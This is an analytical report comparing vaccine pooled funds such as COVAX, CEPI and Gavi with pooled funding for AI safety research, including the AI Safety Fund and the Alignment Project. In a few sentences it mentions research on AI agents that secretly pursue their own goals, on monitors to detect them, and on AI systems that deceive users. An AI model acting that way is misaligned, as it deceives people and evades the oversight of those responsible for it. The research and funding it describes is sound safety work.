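| Date | Doses delivered |
|---|---|
| 24 February 2021 | First delivery to a country that did not pay for its doses: 600,000 to Ghana |
| Early June 2021 | About 80 million |
| Early September 2021 | About 240 million |
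| End of 2021 | Close to 1 billion, to 144 countries |
| End of 2023 | Almost 2 billion, to 146 countries |

The figure for the end of 2021 comes from 3ie, which supports evaluations of development programmes, and the final total comes from Itad. About three quarters of the first billion doses arrived in the last four months of 2021. By then many rich countries had offered a first vaccine to every adult who wanted one and were giving boosters.

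COVAX's money came late. By the end of 2020 contributors had promised its fund for poorer countries about US$2.4 billion. By June 2021 the total was US$9.6 billion, but manufacturers had already sold most of their early production. Governments that could pay in the summer of 2020, before anyone knew which vaccines would work, got places near the front of the queue. COVAX had to raise money first, and much of what it raised depended on governments that were competing with it for doses.

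These bilateral deals also weakened COVAX, which was based on the idea that a pool including rich countries has more bargaining power. Rich governments could join COVAX and still sign their own contracts with manufacturers, and most did. COVAX then became mainly a purchasing programme for countries that had no alternative.

Export limits did the most immediate damage. COVAX had planned to get most of its early supply from the Serum Institute of India, which made the Oxford vaccine under licence. In March 2021, as infections surged, India stopped the exports, and the Serum Institute did not resume deliveries to COVAX until November. COVAX could have reduced this risk by ordering from more manufacturers earlier, but it would have needed the money in 2020. Gavi also paid Novavax US$700 million in advance for a vaccine that came too late, and had to go to arbitration to recover part of the money.

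In May 2022, only about 16% of people in low-income countries had received at least one dose of a COVID-19 vaccine, compared with 65% of the world's population, according to a CEPI statement in the Center for Vaccine Ethics and Policy's *CEPI* (2022). CEPI called this "wholly unacceptable".

Itad's evaluation of COVAX's first two years, as summarised by 3ie, found that its distribution of doses was broadly fair and prioritised poorer countries, but vaccination rates were still very unequal. COVAX could decide where its own doses went, but not how many doses rich countries bought elsewhere. It also had limited control over what happened after delivery. Some countries received large donations of doses that were close to expiry and did not have enough refrigerators or health workers to use them in time.

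In its response to its mid-term review, CEPI says that COVAX saved an estimated 2.7 million lives in the countries that received free doses. Researchers modelled this figure by subtracting the estimated deaths with the doses from the estimated deaths without them. The result is plausible, but it depends on the assumption that these countries would not have found other vaccines. Some would have bought from China or received donations directly, as several did anyway.

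In *The Lancet Infectious Diseases*, Watson and colleagues (2022) used modelling to estimate that vaccination in low-income countries would have prevented 45% more deaths if each country had met COVAX's goal of vaccinating 20% of its people by the end of 2021.

The organisations that ran COVAX also paid for the evaluations. Gavi's secretariat commissioned the second, by RTI International (2025), on behalf of all four, and Itad took part again. A consultancy that hopes for further contracts has a reason to soften its criticism, but Itad published unwelcome findings about both COVAX and CEPI, which suggests that its clients did not control the conclusions.

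### The chikungunya vaccine

Chikungunya is a viral disease spread by mosquitoes that causes fever and joint pain, and the pain can last for months. In November 2023 the US Food and Drug Administration approved the first vaccine against it, Valneva's IXCHIQ. This is CEPI's only clear success so far in getting a vaccine licensed for one of its original target diseases, although Valneva had already completed a first human trial when CEPI's support began in 2019.

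The FDA accepted antibody levels as evidence for Valneva's chikungunya vaccine in place of the normal efficacy trial, which some of CEPI's advisers had doubted anyone could run. Researchers had established which level of antibodies protects animals, and Valneva showed that its vaccine produced that level in people. According to the mid-term review, CEPI's early spending on supporting research helped produce both the animal model and this measure of protection. Developers of other chikungunya vaccines can follow the same route. Funding this research may be CEPI's most valuable contribution here, because a company has little reason to pay for knowledge that also helps its competitors.

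It is less clear that CEPI was necessary for the vaccine itself. Travellers from rich countries are a paying market, and Valneva also received a priority review voucher, which it sold for US$103 million. Bavarian Nordic developed a second chikungunya vaccine outside CEPI's programme and obtained US approval for it in February 2025. Without CEPI, travellers would probably still have had a vaccine within a year or two, but poorer countries might have waited much longer. CEPI paid for a trial in Brazilian adolescents and for transferring production to the Instituto Butantan, a public manufacturer in São Paulo. In April 2025 Brazil became the first country with regular outbreaks to approve Valneva's vaccine.

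Serious safety problems soon appeared with IXCHIQ, which contains a live, weakened virus. When France used it during a large outbreak on La Réunion in 2025, doctors reported severe reactions among older people, including deaths. France stopped offering it to people aged 65 and over in April. The European Medicines Agency restricted its use in that age group in May and lifted the restriction in July, advising doctors to use it only where the risk of infection was significant. In August the FDA suspended the US licence, citing further serious cases in which the vaccine seemed to have caused an illness resembling chikungunya.

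The main trial had been too small to rule this out. If none of *n* vaccinated people has a particular reaction, the true rate could still be as high as about 3 ÷ *n*. About 3,000 people received the vaccine in the trial, so it could have missed a reaction that affected one person in 1,000. Only a few hundred were 65 or older, so in that group it could have missed a reaction that affected one in 100. A conventional efficacy trial would have been larger and might have given an earlier warning.

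CEPI had planned to pay for further studies of effectiveness and long-term safety after licensing. In mid-2024 the reviewers found that negotiations over new contracts were delaying these studies, among other activities. Earlier studies might not have caught the problem, since it seems to affect mainly older people and CEPI was concentrating on younger ones. But a fund that helps a product reach the market faster should have the money and contracts for safety monitoring in place before the product is licensed.

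### Lassa, Nipah, MERS and Rift Valley fever

None of CEPI's other original target diseases has a licensed human vaccine. The table shows the position as of the 2024 mid-term review and CEPI's spending under its 2022–2026 plan.

| Disease | Most advanced vaccines in mid-2024 | First budget (US$ million) | Spent by mid-2024 | Expected by end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lassa fever | One in phase 2a in Nigeria, one in phase 1 | 360 | 69 | 191 |
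| Nipah | One ready for phase 2, two in phase 1 | 112 | 24 | 100 |
| MERS, with vaccines against several coronaviruses | Two MERS vaccines in phase 1 | 201 | 103 | 242 |
| Rift Valley fever | One in phase 2a, one past phase 1 | 57 | 14 | 61 |

By mid-2024, none of CEPI's candidates for Lassa, Nipah or MERS had completed phase 2a, which CEPI had first hoped they would do by 2022. COVID-19 partly explains the delay, because it took up most of the staff's attention for two years and led hospitals and laboratories everywhere to postpone other trials.

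CEPI has made the most progress on Lassa. Before CEPI, no Lassa vaccine had reached a human trial. CEPI also paid for a large study of how often people in West Africa catch the disease. Researchers need this information before they can decide where to run an efficacy trial and how many people to enrol. Some of CEPI's supporters had expected a licence by 2026, but the reviewers concluded that the trials would take longer.

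The MERS programme has moved slowly. CEPI wanted nine candidates in phase 1 by the end of 2023 and had two. Its response to the review nonetheless lists a MERS vaccine in phase 2 among its achievements. The reviewers' summary reports strong progress on Rift Valley fever, but a later passage describes a small portfolio moving more slowly than expected. The reviewers had to rely heavily on CEPI's own progress reports and did not interview the staff who ran individual projects, so their judgements on single diseases deserve some caution.

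CEPI's strongest claim to credit is for progress on these diseases. Lassa and Nipah mostly affect poor people in a few countries, and hardly anyone else was paying to develop vaccines against them. One person told the reviewers that the Nipah vaccines would not have reached clinical trials without CEPI. That is only one opinion, but the history supports it. No Nipah vaccine had entered a human trial in the two decades between the discovery of the virus and CEPI's involvement. In December 2025 Oxford began the first phase 2 trial of a Nipah vaccine, in Bangladesh, with CEPI's support.

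The reviewers also tried to test CEPI's influence more formally through process tracing, which sets out each step by which an activity should lead to a result and then looks for evidence that the step took place. They could not confirm with confidence that CEPI's work under the 2022–2026 plan was producing the intended outcomes, because too many investments were late. They thought this might become possible later, perhaps after 2026. Many of CEPI's targets were also vague or too optimistic, which made it difficult to say whether CEPI had met them.

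### The Bundibugyo epidemic

The Democratic Republic of the Congo declared an outbreak of Bundibugyo virus on 15 May 2026. Scientists had known about the virus since 2007, but no vaccine against it had been tested in a human trial. The licensed Ebola vaccine, Merck's Ervebo, targets a different species of Ebola virus.

CEPI's *New research set to strengthen epidemic intelligence and modelling for Bundibugyo virus* (2026) reported more than 7,200 confirmed cases and 3,500 deaths by 13 September. Its *First vaccine designed for Bundibugyo ebolavirus begins efficacy testing in DRC* (2026) reported over 12,100 cases and nearly 6,000 deaths by 30 November. WHO counted slightly more deaths, 6,082 by 29 November, according to Infokava's *Ebola in Congo kills more than 6,000* (2026). Among Ebola outbreaks, only the West African epidemic of 2013–2016 killed more people.

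The outbreak is the closest thing so far to a full test of the 100 Days Mission. The table counts from the declaration because it is hard to say when experts recognised the threat.

| Event | Date in 2026 | Days after the declaration |
|---|---|---|
| Oxford's vaccine enters phase 1 in the United Kingdom | 24 July | 70 |
| Canada authorises Moderna's phase 1 trial | 30 July | 76 |
| End of the first 100 days | 23 August | 100 |
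| First participants in the efficacy trial receive Ervebo | 23 October | 161 |
| First participants in the efficacy trial receive Oxford's vaccine | 30 November | 199 |

After 100 days, two vaccines were in or close to their first safety trials, and neither was near authorisation. The DRC had confirmed 9,552 cases by 21 October, so almost four fifths of the cases known by the end of November came before anyone was vaccinated in the efficacy trial. Benin Web TV's *Ebola Bundibugyo in the DRC* (2026) gives the dates of the phase 1 trials, and UA.News' *DR Congo begins Bundibugyo virus vaccine trials* gives the start of the efficacy trial.

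The response was still faster than in West Africa, where the first field trials took about a year to start. Oxford built its vaccine on the same technology as its COVID-19 vaccine, so its scientists already knew much about doses and manufacture. The Serum Institute made about 620,000 doses before anyone knew whether the vaccine worked, so health workers will not have to wait for production to start if it does. A company would seldom risk money on early doses for this market, because that money is lost if the vaccine fails.

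CEPI has invested in five vaccine candidates designed for Bundibugyo virus. It committed up to US$58.5 million to Moderna's candidate, according to allAfrica's *Uganda Launches Africa's First MMA Ebola Vaccine Trial Amid Outbreak* (2026), and awarded US$3.9 million to model the outbreak and plan the trials. It also funds the efficacy trial, called Tumaini, with money from the European Commission, the US State Department, South Korea, Italy and others. CEPI's *Final preparations underway for pivotal Phase 2/3 Bundibugyo vaccine trial* (2026) names the Congolese research institute INRB and the University of Antwerp as the trial's leaders, and MSF contributes staff and money. Many organisations will share the credit for any success, but it is hard to see who else would have paid for both the vaccines and the trial this quickly.

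Another criticism of CEPI is that it started too late. Ebola had never been one of its main priorities, since other funders seemed to be covering it. Its 2022–2026 plan set aside only US$25 million for filoviruses, the family that includes Ebola and Marburg viruses, and CEPI had spent US$8 million of that by the mid-term review. The reviewers found that its aims for these viruses were not well defined. A phase 1 trial of a Bundibugyo vaccine in 2023 would have cost a small fraction of what CEPI is spending now and could have saved several months. But CEPI could have made the same case for trials against dozens of other viruses, and it could not have paid for them all.

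A vaccine may also have less effect than its efficacy suggests. The trial uses ring vaccination, in which health workers vaccinate the contacts of each confirmed patient, so they must first find those contacts. In early August they were seeing only 78% of the contacts on their lists, against a goal of 95%, and fighting in the region has kept some teams away. AP's *First vaccine designed to protect against a rare virus that causes Ebola* (2026) reported in December that new cases kept appearing among people who were on no list.

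### Replacing a lost American grant

CEPI's other current test is pandemic influenza. The US government had awarded Moderna more than US$700 million to develop mRNA vaccines against strains such as H5 bird flu, but cancelled the awards in May 2025. Moderna had encouraging early results but no money for a large trial. In December 2025 CEPI agreed to provide up to US$54.3 million for a phase 3 trial. In return, Moderna promised that in a pandemic it would reserve a fifth of its production of the vaccine for low- and middle-income countries, at affordable prices.

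CEPI's sum is less than 8% of what the United States withdrew, but it probably had more effect than the roughly US$400 million that CEPI gave Novavax in 2020. Novavax soon had a much richer supporter, while Moderna had just lost its US funding and said it would look for other ways to continue. This suggests that a fund can achieve more by paying for promising work that others have abandoned than by adding to a field in which governments are already spending billions.

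The grant also shows how a pooled fund can protect research from a change of government in one country, though only on a small scale. CEPI can rescue one late-stage vaccine, but its whole budget could not replace US pandemic research if the government gave it up altogether. The vaccine has not yet been tested in a pandemic, so the promised doses are still only a contractual right.

### Gavi's children and deaths averted

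Gavi reports much larger results, as expected for a fund that buys products already known to work. It says it has helped countries vaccinate more than 1.2 billion children and prevent over 20 million deaths since 2000. The number of children vaccinated comes mainly from records and surveys of who received which vaccine, while the number of deaths prevented is estimated with models.

Gavi relies largely on the Vaccine Impact Modelling Consortium, a network of research groups coordinated from Imperial College London, to estimate deaths averted. For most diseases, at least two groups build separate models so the estimate does not depend on one team's assumptions. Each group simulates a country twice, once with the vaccination that took place and once without any. The difference in deaths between the two simulations is the number of deaths averted. This includes deaths that would have come decades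 later from diseases such as liver cancer caused by hepatitis B.

An invented example shows where attribution comes in. Suppose a country has one million births a year, and five of every 1,000 children would die of a certain disease without a vaccine. The vaccine prevents 80% of these deaths, and 90% of children receive it:

Deaths averted = 1,000,000 × 0.005 × 0.80 × 0.90 = 3,600

If Gavi paid for the vaccine, it can report 3,600 deaths averted with its support. But if the government would have vaccinated 30% of children without Gavi, averting 1,200 deaths, then Gavi's support averted only 2,400. The model measures the vaccine's effect correctly in both cases, but it doesn't estimate who would have bought the vaccine without Gavi.

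Jaupart, Dipple and Dercon (2019), in *BMJ Global Health*, compared vaccination rates before and after Gavi began, in countries that qualified for its support and in countries that did not. They estimated that Gavi raised coverage of the vaccine against diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough by about 12 percentage points and of the measles vaccine by about nine, and also reduced child deaths. Poor countries received other kinds of aid in the same years, which may explain part of the difference. But this is still better evidence of causation than anything available for CEPI, because Gavi worked in dozens of countries and researchers could compare them with countries that did not qualify.

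Gavi missed one of its main goals for 2021–2025, to reduce the number of "zero-dose" children by a quarter from the 2019 level. These children have not received a first dose of the basic vaccine against diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough. WHO and UNICEF estimated that there were 14.3 million of them worldwide in 2024, 1.4 million more than in 2019. Most live in countries that Gavi supports. The pandemic disrupted routine vaccination, and wars in countries such as Sudan kept health workers from reaching many families.

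The average number of deaths prevented can look good while the worst-off children fall further behind. Gavi can raise its totals by adding another vaccine for children who already visit a clinic, while finding a child in a war zone costs much more and adds only one to the count. A fund that reports a single total will be tempted to favor the easier cases. Gavi's separate target for zero-dose children at least made its failure to reach them visible.

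### The best-supported results

There is good evidence that a pooled fund can commit money quickly in an emergency, as CEPI did in January 2020 and again in 2026. CEPI has been much slower at other times. By May 2024, almost halfway through its 2022–2026 plan, it had spent US$652 million of a planned US$2.6 billion, and its managers expected to have US$700 million to US$1.2 billion left at the end. Research partners complained to the reviewers about unclear procedures and approvals that went from one committee to another. A call for proposals to work with Oxford, opened in August 2022, had produced two contracts by July 2024. A lack of staff cannot be the whole explanation, because CEPI had grown from 33 employees in 2018 to 244 in 2023. The reviewers pointed to unrealistic schedules, repeated changes of priority and managers who preferred consensus to making a decision.

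CEPI also spread its COVID-19 investments well. A summary of findings on COVAX's research investments, published by the Center for Global Development, concludes that the responsible committee did "a credible job of building a portfolio with the funding available". The summary lists two people from CEPI among its contributors, so it is not fully independent, but the range of technologies and manufacturers among the seven licensed vaccines supports its conclusion. CEPI has only a few candidates for each of its other diseases, and the reviewers saw a high risk of a whole programme failing. Most of its partners on those diseases are small companies with little experience of large trials or mass production.

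Gavi's effect on vaccine markets is one of the funds' clearest achievements. In 2001 a single company supplied its pentavalent vaccine, at more than US$3 a dose. Gavi's promise of steady demand brought in several Indian manufacturers, and in 2016 UNICEF negotiated an average price of US$0.84 a dose for the following three years. Prices fell more slowly than Gavi had hoped, and some of the fall would have happened anyway as production methods improved. But poor countries buying separately could not have offered manufacturers a market of that size. CEPI has no comparable result, because it has brought few products to the point of large-scale purchase.

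The evidence on access is mixed. Assessors reviewing CEPI's first years called its implementation of access terms "solid" but said the terms' real impact could not be judged until people needed the vaccines in an epidemic (CEPI, 2021). COVID-19 then showed that a fund can obtain rights to doses and still receive them too late. Many of CEPI's contracts from that time committed companies only to reasonable or best efforts. The Bundibugyo vaccines may be a fairer test, since no rich country is trying to buy up the doses. CEPI, Oxford and the Serum Institute have promised a rapid and affordable supply, while MSF wants prices that reflect the cost of production plus a reasonable profit.

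## Pooled funds for AI safety research so far

AI developers have helped pay for two pooled funds for safety research. Their association now runs one, the AI Safety Fund, and a British government institute leads the other, the Alignment Project. The two funds have raised roughly US$46 million in total. By comparison, CEPI has committed up to US$58.5 million to Moderna's Bundibugyo vaccine alone.

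### The AI Safety Fund

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI set up the AI Safety Fund in October 2023, shortly after founding an association, the Frontier Model Forum. The Forum's *AI Safety Fund* puts the total at over US$10 million and lists four philanthropic contributors: Schmidt Sciences, the Packard and McGovern foundations, and Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn. The Forum does not say how much each contributor gave, so outsiders cannot tell whether the companies or the philanthropists supplied most of the money.

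The fund made its first grants in April 2024. The Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund initiates first round of research grants* lists three priorities for later rounds: identifying serious risks from the most advanced models, evaluating ways to deal with them, and putting the remedies into practice.

Its next calls were much more specific. The AI Safety Fund's biosecurity *RFP* (2024) asked for, among other things, tests of whether language models could help someone hide work on a biological weapon, and ways to remove dangerous knowledge from a model. Its cybersecurity *RFP* (2024) asked for "uplift studies", which compare people's performance on a task with and without an AI system. Both calls offered US$350,000 to US$600,000 for projects of up to a year. The fund's *AI Agent Verification and Evaluation* (2024) set a minimum of US$500,000 for research on AI agents, again for up to a year.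 A year is long enough to test a current model but short for a new research programme that first has to hire people.

With these calls, the fund published its selection criteria, a conflict-of-interest policy and a template grant agreement, whereas CEPI had no draft contract ready when it opened its first call. Applicants to the AI Safety Fund had to explain how other scientists would check their findings and how they would handle dangerous results. The fund also said it was independent of its contributors and promised that criticizing them would not disqualify a proposal. Researchers needed that promise because a study showing that a model helps with a cyberattack may embarrass a company that paid for it.

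In December 2025 the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* named 11 recipients, chosen from more than 100 proposals, that together had received over US$5 million. Apollo Research, for example, is building monitors to detect AI agents that secretly pursue their own goals, and SecureBio is testing whether agents can carry out tasks that would enable large-scale harm. The announcement came almost 11 months after the deadline for biosecurity and cybersecurity proposals, although the recipients may have heard earlier. This was hardly faster than CEPI's first round, which involved much larger sums and negotiations over vaccine rights.

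The Meridian Institute, a separate non-profit, had managed the fund from the start, but announced in June 2025 that it was closing down. The Frontier Model Forum then took over directly. An association of four contributors to the fund therefore now manages money meant for independent research, including research on their own products. GHIT also takes money from companies, but keeps them out of its management and grant selection.

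The Frontier Model Forum plans to spend what remains on narrow projects that address "urgent bottlenecks". Developers may well know best where research is stuck, but they may also find a problem more urgent if it delays their next product than if it raises doubts about that product. The Forum did not say in its announcement who would choose these projects or whether Meridian's conflict-of-interest policy still applied. The remaining sum is small, since the second round alone used about half of the original US$10 million. But the case shows that the fund's separation from its contributors depended heavily on one contractor. CEPI wrote its separation into its articles of association, which the contributors cannot change without the independent board members.

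### The Alignment Project's money

Alignment research tries to make AI systems act as people intend and to keep them under human control. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests advanced models for the British government, launched the Alignment Project in July 2025 to fund such research anywhere in the world. The UK government described it in *The Alignment Project* as a £15 million fund. By February 2026 it had grown to £27 million, or about US$36 million. That is around 1% of what CEPI's plan for 2027–2031 would cost.

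It is still a large sum for this field. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* estimated that Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), the field's largest philanthropic funder, had spent about US$12 million on technical alignment and oversight projects in the previous year.

The Alignment Project has 16 backers of very different kinds:

| Type | Backers |
|---|---|
| Governments and research bodies | UK AISI, UK Research and Innovation, the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, the Canadian and Australian AI safety institutes, the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR) |
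| Companies | OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services |
| Philanthropic organisations | Schmidt Sciences, Halcyon Futures, Renaissance Philanthropy, AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund |
| Venture investors | Safe AI Fund, Sympatico Ventures |

Among the funders, Amazon Web Services provides computing rather than cash, and DIGIT reported at the launch that the project would offer up to £5 million in cloud credits. The venture investors can buy shares in companies that apply, so unlike CEPI's "investors", they may earn a financial return. When AISI announced the first grants, OpenAI's was the only contribution it gave a figure for, £5.6 million (US$7.5 million), or about a fifth of the total.

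UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. AISI shortlisted 101 and announced 60 grants in February 2026, which would average about £450,000 each if they used the whole £27 million. Among the grantees, the economists Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris are studying how rules and incentives could keep AI systems under control. Stanford researchers Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli are trying to make the outcome of AI training easier to predict.

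### Who chooses the Alignment Project's grants

AISI published the research priorities along with five criteria that every proposal had to meet: relevance, feasibility, innovation, practical use and a team able to deliver. A group of outside advisers helps guide the project.

According to UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025), AISI's "research sponsors" first judged short expressions of interest, then spent several weeks helping the shortlisted teams improve their plans and budgets. A separate panel reviewed the full applications, and a selection board made the decisions. The sponsors could not sit on the final panel, because AISI did not want people to judge proposals they had helped write.

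This separation protects only the second stage. About 700 of the roughly 740 unsuccessful applications failed at the first stage, where the sponsors reviewed them. Nearly three fifths of the shortlisted teams then got a grant. AISI's staff therefore had more influence over the result than the panel or the board, at least judging by these numbers. AISI did not name the board's members in its guidance or reserve seats for contributors.

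Each contributor can also score applications by its own criteria and attach its own terms to a grant (UK AISI, *How to apply*). Some of the money moves through the contributors' own programmes. Amii (2026), a Canadian AI institute, reported that two of its research projects had received Alignment Project funding through CIFAR's Canadian AI Safety Institute Research Program. The Alignment Project is therefore only partly a pooled fund. Its contributors share a call for applications and a review process, but they do not fully merge their money or decisions.

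A contributor in this position hardly needs a veto, since it can presumably leave a project it dislikes to the others, and the project fails only if none of them will pay. This arrangement probably made it easier to bring in governments, companies and venture investors, which all have different legal rules. But no single body is responsible for the whole set of projects. CEPI's advisers, by contrast, could recommend two low-scoring vaccine proposals because they wanted a variety of technologies. Contributors who choose separately may all prefer the same safe proposals, leaving gaps unless somebody looks for them and has money to fill them.

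OpenAI says in *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* that its grant, which Renaissance Philanthropy helps to administer, did not influence the selection process. The timing supports this, since OpenAI joined after experts had reviewed the proposals. Its £5.6 million let AISI fund more of the vetted projects in that round, about a dozen at the average grant size. A company can stay out of the first selection by joining after the review, but reviewers in any later round will know that it is a contributor.

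A fund of this kind has other connections to manage. AISI tests models made by companies that help pay for the project it leads. It also lists among its expert advisers Zico Kolter, who joined OpenAI's board in 2024, and Yoshua Bengio, whose non-profit laboratory LawZero won one of the first grants. None of this shows favouritism. The advisers' stated role is to guide the research focus, and AISI says it considers conflicts of interest from the first review on. But the field is small, so the best advisers will often have ties to applicants or contributors. Gavi's minutes record who left the room for which decision, and a similar record would let outsiders check how conflicts were handled.

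### Rights, results and the missing second round

Grant recipients own what they invent, but the Alignment Project gets a free, worldwide licence to use it and can pass that licence on to others. In principle, AISI could therefore give a useful safety method to every developer, including competitors of the company that helped pay for it. CEPI's Public Health License is narrower because it is tied to outbreaks.

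The rules on publication are much vaguer. UK AISI told applicants that any restrictions would depend on the project and the source of its money, and that they should ask the funder before releasing results. Such restrictions may be reasonable for a start-up with trade secrets, but it would be a serious weakness if a developer could delay a study that found fault with its models, and AISI did not rule that out. The AI Safety Fund had promised that criticism of contributors would not count against an applicant, but AISI made no such promise.

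AISI normally pays monthly for work already done, although it can make one advance payment in exceptional cases. A university can wait for the money, but a small non-profit may struggle to pay its staff in the meantime.

When AISI announced the first grants, it promised a second round for the summer, as did DSIT's press release, *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*. In March, UK AISI's *Our priority research areas* still told researchers to expect one. By August, UK AISI's *The Alignment Project* said, without giving a reason, that a similar programme was "unlikely" in 2026, though AISI expected to run other academic grant programmes. The project had by then awarded over £27 million to more than 60 projects, so it may have spent all its funds.

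Unlike the health funds, the Alignment Project has not announced a replenishment, although it added contributors during its first round. Its guidance recommended projects of six to 24 months, or four to six months where AISI paid directly. Many of the first teams will therefore need new money by early 2028 at the latest, and they do not know whether the project will still be making grants then.

### Other joint money

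Governments and developers have made larger commitments since then, but not to pooled research funds. In September 2026 Canada and Germany together promised C$300 million to LawZero, which is building an AI system to monitor and restrain other AI systems. This is several times what the Alignment Project has spent on all its projects. BetaKit's *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany* reports that LawZero will open an office in Berlin and set up its computing infrastructure in Canada, so each country will host part of the work.

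Two governments can agree to fund one laboratory much faster than 16 backers can agree on a programme, and the laboratory gets enough money to plan ahead. But all the money goes to one organisation's approach to the problem. LawZero says it chose to be a non-profit to protect itself from market and government pressure, but it now has to satisfy two governments at the next round of funding.

In October the British government announced an AI Biosecurity Lab, which will use AI to detect and monitor biological threats. According to EconoTimes' *UK Directs £415 Million in Listed AI Funding to Security Programs* (2026), the government will pay £100 million, OpenAI will add £100 million in computing and model credits, and Anthropic will add up to £100 million in credits, model access and technical support. If a fund allocated votes by contribution and counted these contributions at face value, the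 two companies would have up to two thirds of the votes without paying any cash. A credit costs a company less than its list price, particularly if the computers would otherwise be idle.

The lab will mostly use AI to protect people from diseases, so it is only partly a safety research project. The same package gives AISI another £120 million for testing, research and technical standards, more than four times the Alignment Project's total. *UK vows 100 mn euros for biosecurity lab with OpenAI, Anthropic* (Reid, 2026) calls AISI the best-funded government agency that regularly evaluates the most advanced models. AISI could use some of the new money for grants, but no other contributors would keep the programme going if the British government's priorities changed.

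Private donors had begun pooling money much earlier. The Long-Term Future Fund, which started in 2017, collects donations for work on AI safety and other risks to humanity's future. A small group of fund managers chooses the grants, and donors get no vote, however much they give. This arrangement is simple and cheap to run, but it relies on donors trusting a few people, and a government would probably want more say over public money.

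### Proposals for larger funds

The best-known proposal to draw on Gavi aims to widen access to AI rather than fund safety research. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart, Trager and colleagues, 2023) outlines several bodies that governments could create. One of them, the Frontier AI Collaborative, would be a partnership of governments and companies that develops or acquires advanced AI systems and gives poorer countries access to them. It would closely resemble Gavi in helping countries obtain a product that already exists elsewhere or that a company can be paid to make.

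For safety research, Ho and colleagues proposed an AI Safety Project, a large collaboration like CERN, the European particle physics laboratory. It would bring researchers together and give them computing power and access to advanced models. They warned that the project might draw safety researchers away from the companies that build the models, where the researchers may do more good, and that the companies might refuse access to protect their secrets. Governments have created neither institution. The Alignment Project does a small part of what the AI Safety Project would do, by paying teams where they already work.

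The member countries of CERN, a joint laboratory, pay according to national income, but each has one vote on the council, so Germany, the largest contributor, has the same formal vote as Estonia. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, promised in 2024 to pool Europe's resources for AI research in a similar way. The Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, set out a design in *Building CERN for AI* (2025) and estimated that it would cost €30 billion to €35 billion over the first three years.

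The Commission started much smaller, launching a pilot called RAISE in November 2025 with about €107 million from Horizon Europe, the programme that also supports CEPI. RAISE connects existing institutions and covers both research on AI and the use of AI in other sciences. The idea of pooling comes from CERN, but RAISE has no central laboratory and its budget is far below the one proposed.

A third proposal, from *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025), is for developers to pay into an AI Assessment Fund, which would select and pay the outside experts who assess their models. Developers often choose and pay these experts themselves, which gives the experts a reason to be lenient. Koivula and Tlaie based the idea on Germany's TÜV rather than on a health fund. TÜV grew out of an association that business owners founded to inspect steam boilers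 after a fatal explosion.

Each company might contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI:

US$19 billion × 0.0005 = US$9.5 million  
US$100 billion × 0.0005 = US$50 million

These sums use the companies' total capital spending, so contributions would be lower if part of that spending served other purposes. A formula has an advantage over the health funds' pledges because the fund would grow with the industry and would not have to campaign for money every few years. But somebody would have to verify the spending figures, and because the formula is voluntary, a company could still leave after a bad assessment.

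Koivula and Tlaie wanted an independent non-profit organisation to run the fund, with advice from companies and civil society. The organisation would rotate assessors who worked with a single company and give them a protected way to report interference. Koivula and Tlaie suggested that the Frontier Model Forum could start the fund by expanding the AI Safety Fund, and cited Meridian's management of the AI Safety Fund as a precedent. But Meridian had announced its own closure the month before.

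The Forum has not announced such an expansion. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026) reports that three developers instead plan a safety standards body without government oversight, which they hope to launch by early 2027. Common standards would make assessments easier to compare, but the assessors would still not be independent if each company chose and paid its own.

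### Sums and decision rights beside CEPI's

The two AI funds resemble CEPI most in how they invite and review proposals. The main difference is that neither has published rules on contributors' rights comparable to CEPI's. A government can read, before it contributes to CEPI, how many votes it will have and which investments need approval from CEPI's council.

| | AI Safety Fund | Alignment Project | CEPI |
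|---|---|---|---|
| Contributors | Four developers, four philanthropic funders | Governments, companies, philanthropic organisations, venture investors | Governments, European Commission, foundations |
| Size | Over US$10m since 2023 | Over £27m (about US$36m) in one round | US$3.6bn plan for 2027–2031, not yet fully funded |
| Form of support | Grants; shares by contributor not published | Cash, computing credits, venture capital | Cash |
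| Who sets topics | The fund's managers, through calls for proposals | AISI, guided by outside advisers | Board, advised by scientists |
| Who picks projects | Meridian managed selection at first; the Forum has not said who decides now | Selection board, after AISI staff draw up the shortlist | Board, or its investment committee up to US$50m |
| Contributors' formal power | No voting rules published | Each may apply its own criteria and terms | Four of 12 board votes; council approval above US$100m |
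| What outsiders can read | Calls, criteria, conflict-of-interest policy, recipients' names | Criteria, application rules, list of recipients | Articles, voting rules, reviews of access terms |

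## Which parts of the health model fit AI safety research

A larger AI safety fund could copy CEPI's five-year funding rounds, voting rules, access terms and staged payments. But CEPI designed these for vaccines, and AI safety research differs from vaccine research in ways that affect each.

### What the two fields share

A method that stops AI systems from deceiving their users protects people everywhere, and developers that paid nothing for it can copy it. Ho and colleagues suggested in *International Institutions for Advanced AI* that safety may be underfunded because it is a public good. Supporters of a joint AI laboratory make a similar argument, according to an analysis by Chatham House, a British policy institute. They expect profit-driven companies to produce too few robustness tests, auditing tools and datasets for detecting harmful bias. This work resembles the supporting research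 CEPI funded in its chikungunya programme.

Both fields face sudden demand. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie et al., 2026) reports that Apollo Research and UK AISI had less than a week to evaluate Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. CEPI already had terms in place with two of its first three partners before COVID-19. An AI fund could prepare in the same way by signing standing agreements with testing teams and completing the security checks before anyone knows which model they will test.

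Contributors to an AI fund would be rivals, as vaccine manufacturers are at Gavi. *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia all signed the same voluntary safety commitments in September 2026. Signing a document is much easier than sharing money or models, and competitors that pool resources may break antitrust law. Koivula and Tlaie thought an independent non-profit administrator would help with that problem.

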